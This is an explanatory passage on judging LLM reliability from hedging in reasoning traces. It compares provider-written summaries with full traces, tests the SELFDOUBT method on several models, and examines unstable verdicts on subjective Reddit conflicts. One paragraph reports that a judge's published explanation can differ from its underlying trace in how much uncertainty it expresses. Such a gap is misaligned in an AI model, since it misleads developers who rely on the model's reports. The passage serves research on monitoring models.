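Many commercial models do not show their full reasoning. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, *SELFDOUBT* had only summaries written by each provider's system. About 35% of the summaries contained no hedges, compared with 18% of the full traces from the other models. The summaries may have left out expressions of doubt, but the gap could also reflect differences between the models.

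Summaries can still be informative. Claude was right on 98.1% of the questions where its summary contained no hedges. For Gemini, however, only seven of 775 summaries had no hedges, and only four of those seven accompanied right answers. The researchers switched off the no-hedging rule for Gemini because it had too few examples to rely on. A provider could also alter the hedge counts by changing how it writes summaries, even if the judge and its verdicts stayed the same.

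A judge's published explanation is not a good substitute for its trace, because a developer who sees only the explanation can misjudge how much the model hedged. In the moral-judgment study, the wording of uncertainty differed by about a third between trace and explanation for QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but by only 3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Hedging on subjective items

A judge should be uncertain about some items. If two essays are equally good, "either could be better" is accurate, and a judge that sounds certain is overconfident. A developer who treats hedging as a fault would then favour the overconfident trace.

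Such verdicts can be unstable, as the Reddit conflicts show. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva made small changes to a story or retold it from another point of view, four ordinary models changed more than half of their verdicts that nobody was at fault, but only 8.9% of their verdicts that the other person was to blame. Reasoning models reached the same verdict under all three prompt formats tested in 37.9% of cases where they showed checking under every format, compared with 76.2% where they showed none. This suggests that checking is more common on ambiguous conflicts, although the result depends on the same uncertain counts of checking.

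Going back to the fast verdict would not solve the problem on these items. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts were about equally unstable either way, staying the same under all three formats in 67.8% of cases without extended thinking and 69.2% with it. If the judge may declare a tie, heavy hedging could be a reason to consider one. Otherwise, a developer could send the item to a human reviewer.
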